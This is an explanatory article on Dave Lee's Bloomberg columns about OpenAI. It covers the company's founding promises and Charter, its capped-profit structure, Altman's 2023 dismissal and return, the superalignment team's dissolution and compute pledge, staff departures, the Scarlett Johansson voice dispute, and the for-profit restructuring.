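# Dave Lee's columns on OpenAI's safety promises, staff departures and for-profit restructuring

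## Dave Lee's column and what OpenAI had promised

Dave Lee is a technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, the commentary section of the financial news company Bloomberg. Several of his columns concern the gap between the stated mission and the conduct of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In May 2024 he wrote about the resignation of senior safety staff and a dispute over a chatbot's voice. In September 2024 he wrote about a plan to end the founding charity's control of the business, and in April 2026 about the risk that Sam Altman, the chief executive, posed to a stock market listing. The background to all of these columns is the promises OpenAI made between 2015 and 2019, and the five days in November 2023 in which its board dismissed Altman and then had to take him back.

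### A business columnist

Lee became the BBC's Silicon Valley correspondent in 2015, the year OpenAI was founded, and held the job until 2019. He then covered Amazon and other large companies for the Financial Times. Roush (2023), in *FT’s Lee joining Bloomberg Opinion*, reported his move to Bloomberg in February 2023 and listed earlier jobs at the Evening Standard, a London newspaper, and Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists.

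Lee usually writes about companies, products and markets. The September 2026 columns on his website cover Meta's AI agent and Amazon's hostility to it, a $2,000 iPhone, Nvidia's purchase of the AI company Hugging Face, and whether chipmakers' shares would withstand a slowdown in AI development. He also writes about policy. That month he wrote about a possible AI pact between the United States and China, and Bloomberg Government lists a November 2025 column against a White House "power grab" on AI. Neither site lists a column on technical safety research, which is work on making AI systems behave as their makers intend.

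An early column, "Secretive chatbot developers are making a big mistake", which The Japan Times republished in July 2023, gives some idea of how Lee approaches safety. According to the newspaper's summary, he wanted Silicon Valley to be forced to disclose more about how it makes its tools before anyone turned to existential threats. This is a reporter's approach, and it is more useful for comparing what a company promised with what it did than for deciding whether a particular AI system is dangerous.

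### The founding statement and the Charter

Two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, announced the company in a short statement on December 11, 2015 (OpenAI, 2015). It was to be a non-profit research company that would advance "digital intelligence" for the benefit of humanity as a whole, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders reasoned that researchers who owed nobody a profit could focus on how their work affected people. They also wanted to build value for everyone rather than for shareholders, encourage staff to publish, and share any patents with the world.

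The choice of a charity had a lot to do with Google, which owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter to the attorneys general of California and Delaware from legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees, quotes a message that Altman wrote in 2015. He reasoned that if somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, it would be better for someone other than Google to do it first. He imagined a nonprofit through which the technology would belong to the world, while the people working on it received "startup-like compensation", so commercial incentives were part of his thinking before OpenAI existed.

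OpenAI had money difficulties early on. Altman, Elon Musk, Amazon Web Services and other backers committed $1 billion in 2015, though the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years. *Not for Private Gain* puts the donations OpenAI actually raised as a nonprofit at $130.5 million.

OpenAI has also changed its founding language. In the original announcement, which Conn (2015) reprinted the same day in *OpenAI Announced*, the founders hoped to see AI distributed as broadly and evenly "as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quoted the same words. The sentence on OpenAI's website now ends "as possible", without "safely". OpenAI may only have been tidying a clumsy phrase. The changes to its tax filings are harder to dismiss, because the tax authorities can use the mission statement in them to judge whether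 a charity still deserves its exemption. Willison (2026), in *The evolution of OpenAI’s mission statement*, compared the filings year by year. The statement included the words "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" from 2016 until the filing for 2024, when OpenAI cut it to one sentence about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. That cut also removed the word "safely", which OpenAI had added in 2022.

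Willison takes the cut as a sign that OpenAI was now free to think about returns. A more innocent reading is possible, because the shorter sentence matches the charitable purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation, as *Not for Private Gain* quotes them. That legal purpose did not change when the wording on the tax form did. But the phrase about financial return had stayed in the filings for five years after OpenAI took on investors, and by then it no longer described the organisation very well.

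The more exact promises are in the Charter, a one-page statement of principles that OpenAI published in April 2018, according to a separate post by Willison (2026). It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which broadly means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI defines AGI more narrowly, as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The company wrote that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to put someone else's interests before one's own, and company directors ordinarily owe it to the company and its shareholders. OpenAI also promised to act against conflicts of interest among its staff and backers, to do the research needed to make AGI safe, and to press other laboratories to adopt that research.

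OpenAI's Charter included a commitment that a normal company would not make. If another "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping, because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. Under the Charter, a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

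It is unclear how much this bound anyone. OpenAI did not define a value-aligned project, left the terms to case-by-case agreements and named no outside judge, so it would decide whether a competitor deserved its help. It also put no figure on its research commitment until 2023, when it pledged a specific amount of computing power to the superalignment team, its group for keeping far more capable AI under human control. The Charter also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to have any influence over AI's effects. Staff could honestly cite that principle to argue for going faster, or the safety clause to argue for slowing down.

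*Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, sets out five new principles without the stop-and-assist pledge. Euronews (2026) reported the change as the end of OpenAI's promise to step aside. Altman says he expects that OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going on, but he does not make a commitment as the Charter did. He also promises to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change, but he does not mention the Charter or explain what has become of its best-known clause. On his blog the same month, he argued for sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds it alone, an aim that fits poorly with a promise to support a single leading project.

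### The 2019 structure

By early 2019 OpenAI had concluded that it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. Altman later said that OpenAI had tried and failed to raise enough as a nonprofit. A charity cannot sell shares, so in March 2019 OpenAI created a second entity under the charity, OpenAI LP, which could take investors' money (OpenAI, 2019).

The charity, OpenAI Nonprofit, became the general partner, which manages the partnership, and the charity's board controlled the company. Investors and employees became limited partners, with a claim on profits but no right to manage. The company's first duty was to advance the aims of the Charter, and every investor and employee signed an agreement that this duty came first, even if they lost some or all of their stake. OpenAI printed the warning in a large purple box at the top of the paperwork.

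The rules also allowed only a minority of directors to hold a financial stake in the company at any one time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict, including decisions about payouts. The first board under these rules had three employees (Altman, Brockman and Sutskever) and five outsiders. One of the outsiders was Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, whose charitable foundation was among the investors. OpenAI disclosed his board seat and the foundation's investment in the same announcement, but it did not say whether a foundation's holding counted as a director's stake.

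OpenAI also capped investors' returns, which is why the company was called "capped-profit". First-round investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the charity. In an example TechCrunch gave at the time, an investment of $10 million could return at most $1 billion. If that stake earned $600 million, the investor would keep all of it and the charity would receive nothing from it. If it earned $3 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the charity would receive the other $2 billion. Fortune (2024) describes the same 100-fold limit.

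A hundredfold return is very rare, and a cap that high makes no difference to an investment that is excellent but falls short of it. OpenAI defended the cap by saying that its first backers had taken a great risk and that later multiples would be lower, as they seem to have been. According to an online post, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, OpenAI negotiated the later caps investor by investor, and Altman said in 2021 that they had come down to single digits. At a multiple of eight, for example, the investor with $10 million would receive at most $80 million, and the charity would collect the other $2.92 billion of the $3 billion. The caps were potentially worth a great deal to the charity, so it mattered that OpenAI said in 2025, as The Information reported, that it would remove them.

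OpenAI also gave a safety reason for the cap, arguing in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that limited returns would remove its incentive to pursue value without bound and deploy something catastrophic along the way. That argument holds only when returns are near the cap. An investor who has made five times the original stake and could make a hundred still has the usual reasons to want the next product released quickly. The cap determined who would own an enormous fortune if OpenAI ever made one, while the board decided what to build and when to release it.

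Altman described the structure to Congress in similar terms in May 2023. *Not for Private Gain* reproduces his list of safeguards: a charity in full control of the business, directors with a legal duty to its mission, a majority of independent directors without equity, binding profit caps, and AGI reserved for the charity to govern. The attorneys general of Delaware and California could enforce the directors' duty, but members of the public, in whose name the charity existed, could not readily do so. A month later Altman told Bloomberg, "The board can fire me, I think that's important" (quoted in Guest and Meaker, 2023, *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse*).

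### Five days in November 2023

The board did so on Friday, November 17. *Altman and Brockman Out at OpenAI* (Tsai, 2023) quotes its statement, which accused Altman of being "not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and so of hindering its work. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company in protest. Fortune (2023) noted that OpenAI would not tell reporters what the lack of candour had been about. A later Fortune (2023) article reported that a memo sent to staff over the weekend ruled out malfeasance and anything to do with the company's financial, business or safety practices as reasons for the firing.

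Talks about Altman's return began within two days and broke down. According to the day-by-day timeline in Read's newsletter, the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive late on Sunday. He replaced Mira Murati, who had held the post since Friday. Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, then offered Altman and Brockman a new AI team of their own. Sutskever, one of the four directors behind the dismissal, publicly expressed regret for it. About 90 per cent of the staff signed a letter calling on the board to resign. On Tuesday Altman was chief executive again, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *A tale of two camps*. Digital Planet's *OpenAI is a nonprofit-corporate hybrid* reports that three of the directors who had sought his removal left the board. Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially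 reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO* that the company made his return official on November 29 with an initial board of three.

On paper, the control had worked. The directors had the authority to dismiss the chief executive, and when they used it he lost his post that day, without any investor having a vote. But they had no hold on the people and money that made the company worth controlling. Employees had agreed that their financial stakes would not take priority, but that agreement didn't oblige them to stay, and Microsoft's offer gave them a credible place to go. If most of them had left, the charity would have governed a company with almost no staff. The 2019 rules had also been written for about 100 people and no commercial products. By 2023 OpenAI had ChatGPT and a pending share sale that would have let employees turn their stakes into cash, as Skeet (2023) points out in *OpenAI’s board might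 have been dysfunctional–but they made the right choice*. The staff letter is therefore poor evidence about whether the dismissal was justified, since employees could have signed it out of either loyalty to Altman or fear for the share sale.

There is little evidence that the episode was a case of commerce defeating a safety-minded board. Shear wrote that the directors had not removed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi reads later reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal as showing that the cause was a long list of complaints about Altman's honesty with colleagues and directors. The board got much of its information from Murati and felt unable to reveal this, which partly explains its silence.

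But candour and safety are hard to separate in a structure like this. *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* summarises a later interview with Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted for the dismissal and then left. She said that the board learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman did not tell it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he gave it false information about the company's formal safety processes. Toner was a party to the dispute, but if her account is right, the directors could not have carried out the duty Altman had described to Congress six months earlier, because they depended on him for the facts.

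The board was surely responsible for some of the failure. It might have kept more support if it had prepared staff and Microsoft for the decision and explained its reasons, but it would still have faced the same rival employer and the same share sale. Responding to Altman's June remark, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord told Guest and Meaker that it had turned out the board could not fire him, "and that was bad". The charity kept the legal powers it had held before that Friday until OpenAI set about changing the structure itself.

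## May 2024: the safety team's end and the Scarlett Johansson dispute

Six months after Altman's return, the two leaders of OpenAI's superalignment team resigned and the company broke up the team. That same weekend, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT voice that reminded many listeners of the actress Scarlett Johansson, who had turned down an offer to provide one.

Lee returned to the end of the safety team in April 2026, writing in *Altman Is His Own Risk Factor in OpenAI's Mega-IPO* that promises of generous support for "superalignment" teams "turned out to be hollow". He attributes the broader complaint that Altman's competitive impulses pushed safety aside to Altman's critics, but he calls the promises hollow in his own voice. That charge is easier to test than most accusations of insincerity, because OpenAI had stated a figure for what it would give the team.

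Lee describes the team's work loosely, as making sure that AI acts in keeping with humanity's aims. OpenAI announced a narrower job in July 2023, which was to find ways to control superintelligence, a hypothetical AI more capable than all humans combined and so well beyond AGI. OpenAI admitted that it had no way of steering such a system or preventing it from going rogue, and it gave the team four years to find one. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, said in an interview after the launch that nobody knew how to align a vastly smarter system, or make it act as people intend. He wanted to start by aligning the next generation of models, which he thought was much easier.

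### The resignations

Sutskever announced on Tuesday, May 14, that he was leaving OpenAI after almost a decade. In his post, which Fortune (2024) reprinted the following month, he called the company's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous". He wrote that he was confident it would build safe and beneficial AGI under Altman, Brockman and Murati.

Leike resigned within a day and was much less polite. On Friday, May 17, he wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He said his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled to get compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models.

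That day Bloomberg's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist’s Exit* (2024) reported that the superalignment team was effectively gone. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help meet its safety goals. About 25 people remained on the team, according to Kahn's Fortune investigation, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (2024). The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, a member of the team, wrote in *Openness on OpenAI* that the company was splitting the team up and merging it into others.

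The facts fit both OpenAI's description and the critics'. Safety researchers who sit with the people building a model may have more influence over it than a separate group that managers can ignore. But a separate team has a leader whose job is to argue for it and a budget that outsiders can compare with what the company promised. After OpenAI scattered the staff, outsiders had a much harder time telling how much work the company was doing on superintelligence in particular.

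Leike's resignation is better evidence than Sutskever's of the state of safety work that spring. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and Kahn's sources said Sutskever never came back to work afterwards and had no part in directing the team. Aaronson also connected Sutskever's exit with the boardroom fight, but Leike's shocked him and others.

Sutskever's friendly farewell is also hard to take at face value. Zvi Mowshowitz, discussing a New Yorker investigation of April 2026 in *OpenAI #16*, notes that before Altman's firing Sutskever had assembled seventy pages of Slack messages to show why Altman and Brockman should not be running OpenAI. Sutskever may have changed his mind, since he publicly regretted his part in the firing, or he may simply have been courteous. Geoffrey Hinton, the neural network pioneer who had once taught him, told Bloomberg that people like Sutskever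 wanted significant resources for safety and that people like Altman, who were interested in profits, did not. But Hinton did not work at OpenAI, and Sutskever made no such claim in his own post.

Altman first replied that Leike was right that "we have a lot more to do" and that OpenAI was committed to doing it, according to a commentary on the website of the broadcaster KION546. He and Brockman then published a longer answer, in which they thanked Leike and said that safety work had to keep rising to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop, world-class security and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn saw this as a shift from theoretical work on much more powerful models to testing the ones OpenAI was building.

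There is a decent case for that approach, because researchers can experiment on an existing model. Leike, who had wanted to begin with the next generation, would presumably have agreed with much of it. He had complained about priorities and computing power, and neither reply, as reported, addressed computing power.

### The computing pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI committed "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years" to the superalignment effort. "To date" meant that the company had promised a fifth of what it had secured by that month, however much it bought later. The commitment did not include a yearly schedule, and one of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether OpenAI meant 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent a year for four years, or 1 or 2 per cent for three years with the bulk in the fourth.

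Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. By the time it disbanded the team some ten months later, the researchers would have been entitled to about 17 units on the first reading and about four on the second. On the third, they could have expected one or two at most. A team with one and a half units would therefore have been far short of what it was owed on the first reading but roughly on schedule on the third.

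Kahn spoke to half a dozen people familiar with the team, who all said it never received anything close to 20 per cent. It drew a much smaller amount from the ordinary compute budget, which OpenAI reassessed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between budget meetings, but the company's leaders routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Murati, then chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions.

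The team did publish a paper in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to supervise a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. According to one source, the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

People close to the team were well placed to know what it had asked for and what it got. Kahn does not say whether they had seen figures for all the computing power OpenAI had secured, which they would need to calculate an exact percentage. Still, the gap they described was too wide for a moderate error in the total to close. A better reason for caution is that they were all anonymous, and people who have lost an internal contest for resources may not describe it generously. AI chips were also scarce at the time, and Kahn does not report how often OpenAI turned down other teams' requests.

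The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortages began. Five said the problem grew worse after the failed attempt to remove Altman, and that Sutskever had been the only team member with enough standing to win an argument over compute. Another said the shortages went back to the start. If so, that also reflects badly on OpenAI, because the team was short of compute even while Sutskever, one of its leaders, was the company's chief scientist and a board member.

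OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. The company could have argued that more than three of the four years remained, or that it had promised the compute to the effort and not to one team, so safety work elsewhere in the company counted. The wording of the promise allows both arguments, but OpenAI would have needed to publish figures to make either convincing. A single table of allocations, the kind of disclosure Lee had called for in 2023, might have settled the argument.

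Two years later, The New Yorker reported that the team got around 1 to 2 per cent of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by the newsletter Tech Brew. If that percentage refers to the July 2023 total, it is about what the most lenient reading of the pledge would have allowed in the early years. But on that reading, OpenAI would have had to provide nearly all of the compute in the year ending July 2027, and it disbanded the team in the first year of the pledge.

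"Hollow" therefore seems a fair word for the promise. It would be harder to prove that OpenAI broke it, because the wording was so loose that nobody could name the day the company failed to keep it. That is a serious weakness in a commitment that OpenAI had used to show how seriously it took the danger.

### Who left, and what they could say

Besides Leike and Sutskever, at least six safety researchers from several teams had left in recent months, by Kahn's count in late May. One was Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined in 2022 and quit in April 2024. He told the news site Vox that he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership" and in its ability to handle AGI responsibly.

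In August Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that nearly half of the staff who worked on AGI safety had left. Those who left included Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, who had all worked on the December 2023 paper, and John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders.

This is one critic's estimate, made four months after he left the company. The share depends on whom he counted as working on AGI safety and leaves out anyone OpenAI hired in the meantime. People also left for different reasons. Schulman, who went to rival Anthropic, said publicly that he was not leaving over a lack of support for alignment research. Even so, the loss was heavy for a small specialist staff, and it came just when OpenAI was saying it would spread safety through the whole organisation.

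Former employees had a strong financial reason to keep quiet about why they left. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, had seen the agreement that OpenAI gave departing staff, and Willison reproduces her description of it. The agreement's non-disparagement term barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and they could not acknowledge that the term existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the terms, could lose all of their vested equity, the stake in the company that they had already earned. Piper thought this stake was probably worth millions of dollars.

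Companies often pay departing staff extra for their silence, but OpenAI was threatening to take back what people had earned by working there. The terms also went beyond protecting trade secrets. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) points out that they covered criticism based on information already public.

After Vox published the story, Altman wrote that he had not known about the provision and was "genuinely embarrassed". He said that OpenAI had never clawed back anybody's equity and was correcting the paperwork, and that worried former employees could come to him directly. Vox then reported that Altman had signed the incorporation documents that gave the company this power. This does not prove that he knew, since chief executives do sign papers they have not read closely, but it makes his ignorance a poor excuse. OpenAI's restraint in never using the power is also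 only a partial defence, because such a threat works as long as people believe it. Even after Altman apologised, some of Kahn's sources asked for anonymity partly because they feared losing their equity.

The evidence on this point is stronger than the evidence on compute, because Piper had the document and OpenAI apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. These terms also affect how much weight to give other testimony from that spring. Silence or a warm farewell from somebody with millions of dollars at stake is weak evidence of satisfaction. Leike criticised the company openly, so either he had not signed or he was prepared to take the risk.

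The agreements are also hard to reconcile with the Charter's duty to humanity, because the public relied mostly on people who worked at OpenAI to learn whether the company was honouring it. Weeks later, a group of current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies to let staff raise concerns about risk without retaliation.

### The voice called Sky

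The dispute with Johansson began on May 13, when OpenAI demonstrated a new model, GPT-4o. ChatGPT spoke in a voice called Sky, one of five that OpenAI had released in September 2023. Many people thought it sounded like Johansson in the 2013 film *Her*, in which she plays an AI assistant. Altman encouraged the comparison by responding to the demonstration with a one-word post, "her".

Johansson published a statement on May 20, and *Scarlett Johansson said she was forced to hire legal counsel* (Gerut, 2024) reported it the same day. Altman had asked her in September 2023 to voice ChatGPT, telling her that she could help consumers feel comfortable with AI and bridge the gap between technology companies and creative workers. She declined. He approached her again two days before the GPT-4o demonstration, and OpenAI went ahead without an agreement. She found Sky "eerily similar" to her own voice,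 and said that friends and family had noticed the likeness too. Her lawyers asked OpenAI to explain exactly how it had made the voice. The company paused Sky on May 19.

Altman replied that OpenAI had never intended Sky to sound like Johansson and had cast another actress before he contacted Johansson. He apologised for not communicating better. Many people did not believe him, and some speculated online that OpenAI had cloned Johansson's voice or blended it with someone else's.

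Later that week The Washington Post's *OpenAI didn’t copy Scarlett Johansson’s voice for ChatGPT, records show* (2024) largely supported his account. OpenAI had issued a casting call in May 2023 for non-union actors who sounded between 25 and 45 and had "warm, engaging [and] charismatic" voices. It hired the actress behind Sky in June, three months before Altman first approached Johansson. The actress's agent said that OpenAI had never mentioned Johansson or *Her*. Reporters listened to short recordings of her first voice test and found her natural voice identical to Sky.

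Some of this evidence came from interested parties. OpenAI supplied documents, the agent spoke anonymously, and Joanne Jang, who ran the voice project and said that Altman was not closely involved in the casting, worked for OpenAI. The actress's recordings are harder to dismiss. If she already sounded like Sky before OpenAI built the voice, the company did not need Johansson's recordings to produce it.

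Michigan Public's *Voice analysis shows striking similarity between Scarlett Johansson and ChatGPT* (2024) reported a laboratory comparison that supported Johansson's view that the voice sounded like hers. But two people can sound alike, and the comparison cannot show how the similarity came about.

The casting records left the legal question open. In the 1980s, Ford hired an impersonator after the singer Bette Midler refused to lend her voice to its advertisements, and an American appeals court sided with Midler. Mitch Glazier, head of the Recording Industry Association of America, told the Post that Johansson might have a strong case on similar grounds. Mark Humphrey, an intellectual property lawyer, thought a jury would probably have to decide whether listeners could identify Sky as Johansson. He thought Altman's post and two approaches to Johansson counted against OpenAI, and wondered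 why the company would contact her two days before the launch if it had already finished the voice without her in mind. Altman may have wanted a famous voice to add to the other five, which would explain the call but not the post.

The Johansson dispute has little to do with the problem the superalignment team was working on. A company could license every voice it uses and still be unable to control an AI more capable than its staff. The dispute's closest connection to safety is how people respond to a machine that sounds warm. Jang had prepared for users who asked ChatGPT to be their girlfriend, and a film director helped her write a gentle refusal in which ChatGPT offered to be "a cheerleader, not a participant". The commentary on KION546 noted that such a voice lulls the hero of *Her* into infatuation. That kind of attachment may well harm some users, but Johansson's complaint was about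 consent.

The dispute was also about candour, which linked it to the month's other story. Platformer's *OpenAI loses its voice* treated it as one of a series of reversals and apologies since Altman's return, and argued that everyone should worry about how the company had behaved. Kahn also set the doubts about Sky beside the doubts about the computing pledge. It was reasonable to distrust OpenAI's word on one after hearing about the other, but OpenAI probably had not cloned Johansson's voice. It gave reporters documents about the voice within days, but gave Kahn no answer about the computing power.

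## September 2024: the plan to end nonprofit control, and what came of it

On September 25, 2024, Reuters reported that OpenAI planned a restructuring that would end the charity board's control of its core business. The board had dismissed Altman less than a year earlier, and the plan would take away its power to do so again. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, announced the same day that she was leaving. Lee wrote about both in a column that The Seattle Times ran on September 26. The next day, a blog post, *OpenAI* (2024), reproduced long passages of the column, interspersed with the blogger's own, ruder remarks about Altman.

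### Lee's case against the plan

Lee began by editing OpenAI's founding statement, which he thought was badly out of date. In his version, the company's goal was to "advance digital intelligence to generate financial return". He called this clearer and far more accurate than the original.

Lee's argument was mostly about investors. Altman's dismissal had left Microsoft wondering whether its $10 billion AI strategy was about to collapse, and Lee wrote that a change of governance "should stop that from happening again". OpenAI was also about to confirm what he described as the biggest venture capital investment ever, $6.5 billion or more at a valuation of around $150 billion. He wrote that the investors were acting for the good of "their funds and partners", not of humanity.

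OpenAI badly needed their money. Lee cited reported revenue of $3.6 billion a year against costs of more than $5 billion. He knew that OpenAI might become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns, but pointed out that this would not change those figures.

Lee was right about the money. The round closed the following week at $6.6 billion and a valuation of $157 billion, according to press reports collected in *OpenAI to Become For-Profit Company* (2024). The New York Times had also seen documents saying the investment would turn into debt if OpenAI did not become a for-profit business within two years. These terms are better evidence for Lee's argument than anything in his column, because they show that the investors had made the change of structure a condition of the deal.

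The deficit also grew. *The Silicon Valley Bubble (Part 2)*, by the technology critic Ed Zitron on Where's Your Ed At, cites OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which show revenue of $13.07 billion, spending of $34 billion and a loss of $21 billion. OpenAI therefore spent $2.60 for every dollar it took in that year, up from about $1.40 on Lee's earlier figures.

But a company can need investors without having profit as its goal. OpenAI would answer Lee that the money pays for computing power, which it needs to pursue its mission. Telling whether profit is the means or the end requires knowing who can overrule the people earning it, so the board's loss of control was the most important part of the plan.

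Four days later, Lee's Bloomberg colleague Parmy Olson (2024) treated the restructuring as a warning about Silicon Valley's obsession with having a "mission" in *OpenAI Is Shattering Big Tech's Promises of a Better World*. Lee kept to OpenAI's board, its finances and the people who were leaving.

### Murati and the pattern of departures

Murati had worked at OpenAI for six and a half years, according to Axios (2024). She said she wanted time and space for her "own exploration". Within hours, two research leaders also announced that they were leaving: Bob McGrew, by then chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, who ran post-training, the work that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant.

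Daring Fireball's *CTO Mira Murati Abruptly Leaves OpenAI* (2024) listed them with Sutskever, Leike and John Schulman, who had all resigned since May, and contrasted the turmoil with decades of stable leadership at OpenAI's partners Microsoft and Apple. Some accounts overstated the departures. In *Only one person is left from this iconic photo*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) wrote that Altman was the only person in a well-known picture of the leadership team who was still at OpenAI. Brockman, who was also in the picture, had only taken leave and came back in November.

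Lee wrote that Sutskever's exit fit a pattern of departures by senior people whose parting messages "(or future actions)" suggested concern about OpenAI's direction under Altman. He said nobody yet knew Murati's plans, but he thought her exit resembled in some ways those of executives who had gone on to join or start competing AI companies.

Lee guessed correctly about Murati, who founded a rival, Thinking Machines Lab, where Zoph joined her. But Kahn and Goldman (2026) reported in *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* that several key employees, including Zoph, left the new company in January 2026 and returned to OpenAI. Zoph may have changed his mind about OpenAI, or he may never have left over its direction.

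The claim about shared concern is weaker, largely because it includes the words "or future actions". Lee can therefore count founding a competitor as a sign of worry, though a famous researcher might also do so to become rich or to run a laboratory. The inference is reasonable for Sutskever, whose new company, Safe Superintelligence, had raised $1 billion and pledged to work only on safety. Lee doubted that the pledge would last, given that the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was among the backers. The inference is much less convincing for Murati and McGrew, who by Kahn's account had both played a part in refusing the superalignment team computing power, and so in any neglect of safety at OpenAI.

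Dean Ball, a technology policy writer, offered other explanations for the departures that week in Hyperdimensional's *The OpenAI Pastiche Edition*. He was answering AI safety advocates on social media, not Lee, but his objection also applies to the pattern Lee described. He wrote of McGrew and Zoph that "senior executives leave companies all the time", and suggested that Altman might have pushed them out for disloyalty or that they might have been tired. Ball also suggested that OpenAI had come to see AGI as a matter of building data centres and striking deals, which might not appeal to people who had joined to do science. One of his readers added that OpenAI had just released o1, a model that works through a problem before answering, and that McGrew's farewell note had mentioned finishing it.

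Ball did not claim that any of these explanations was true, and he made an exception for Murati. He said her departure "raises eyebrows" because, by Altman's account, she told him she was leaving only hours before the rest of the company heard.

Nelson Phillips, a management professor, gave Lee's reading some support. He asked whether the executives were fleeing a badly run company or whether OpenAI had simply outgrown its founding team. In *All the Buzz Around OpenAI*, he thought many had left at least partly because they were uncomfortable with the speed of development. But of the six senior people who resigned between May and September, only Leike publicly blamed the company's priorities. Lee had good evidence that Altman was losing his senior colleagues, but much less that they were leaving for the same reason.

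### The December plan and the attorneys general

OpenAI set out its plan on December 27, 2024, in *Why OpenAI’s Structure Must Evolve To Advance Our Mission*. The company proposed to turn its business into a Delaware public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and OpenAI's mission as its public purpose. Ghaffary (2024), in *OpenAI considers morphing into a for-profit business that risks triggering Elon Musk*, described the proposed structure as a more conventional money-making corporation alongside a nonprofit arm.

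The new corporation would run the business. The charity would receive shares in it and spend the proceeds on causes such as health care, education and science. It would have been very rich but would no longer have controlled the company developing AGI. This was close to what the press had reported in September, when Meyer and Goldman (2024), in *Mira Murati’s exit sets the stage for OpenAI’s reinvention*, described a charity reduced to a minority shareholder, an end to the cap on profits and a stake for Altman.

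OpenAI mainly argued that it needed enormous amounts of capital and could raise it only on the conventional terms its competitors offered. Altman later added that capped profits had made sense when one company looked likely to dominate AGI, but not in a world with many good AGI companies. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, also begins with the commercial race that followed ChatGPT's release, in which OpenAI and Anthropic both raised billions.

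Ball saw little to fear in OpenAI becoming a public benefit corporation, since Anthropic already was one and few people thought it less careful than OpenAI. He also considered nonprofit law less sophisticated and robust than ordinary corporate law. Both points are fair, but a company's legal form does not settle who chooses its directors. Anthropic had a separate trust, with no financial stake in the company, that could elect some of its board. Under the December plan, OpenAI would have given up its equivalent, control by the nonprofit.

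Outsiders also find it hard to hold a public benefit corporation to its purpose. Delaware law requires the directors to balance the purpose against shareholders' interests, but it does not specify how much weight each should get. Only shareholders can sue over the balance, and those suing generally need to own at least 2 per cent of the shares between them.

OpenAI's charity was a Delaware non-stock corporation. Chicago Booth's *Profit or Purpose* explains that such a corporation has no owners or shareholders. To change its structure, OpenAI had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it was incorporated, and California, where it was based.

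*Not for Private Gain*, a letter sent to both attorneys general in April 2025, asked them to stop the plan. It complained that OpenAI had never explained how ending nonprofit control would advance the charity's purpose. It also asked why the safeguards that Altman had praised to Congress in 2023 had become obstacles to the mission by 2024. And it warned the attorneys general that the restructuring would remove their power to protect the public.

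The question about the safeguards was a good one, because OpenAI had mostly explained why the change would suit investors. The best answer OpenAI could have given was already in its Charter, which said it had to be at the cutting edge to have any influence. A charity in full control of a company that had run out of money would have little effect on AGI. That argument supports offering investors better terms, but not ending the charity's control. OpenAI could have removed the profit cap and still let the charity appoint the board.

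OpenAI ended up doing roughly that. On May 5, 2025, after discussions with both attorneys general, it announced that the nonprofit would stay in control of the new corporation. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer who had worked on the open letter, said in the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *Don't believe OpenAI's "nonprofit" spin* that it was a mistake to see the announcement as a big shift. He thought the right response was to keep up the pressure.

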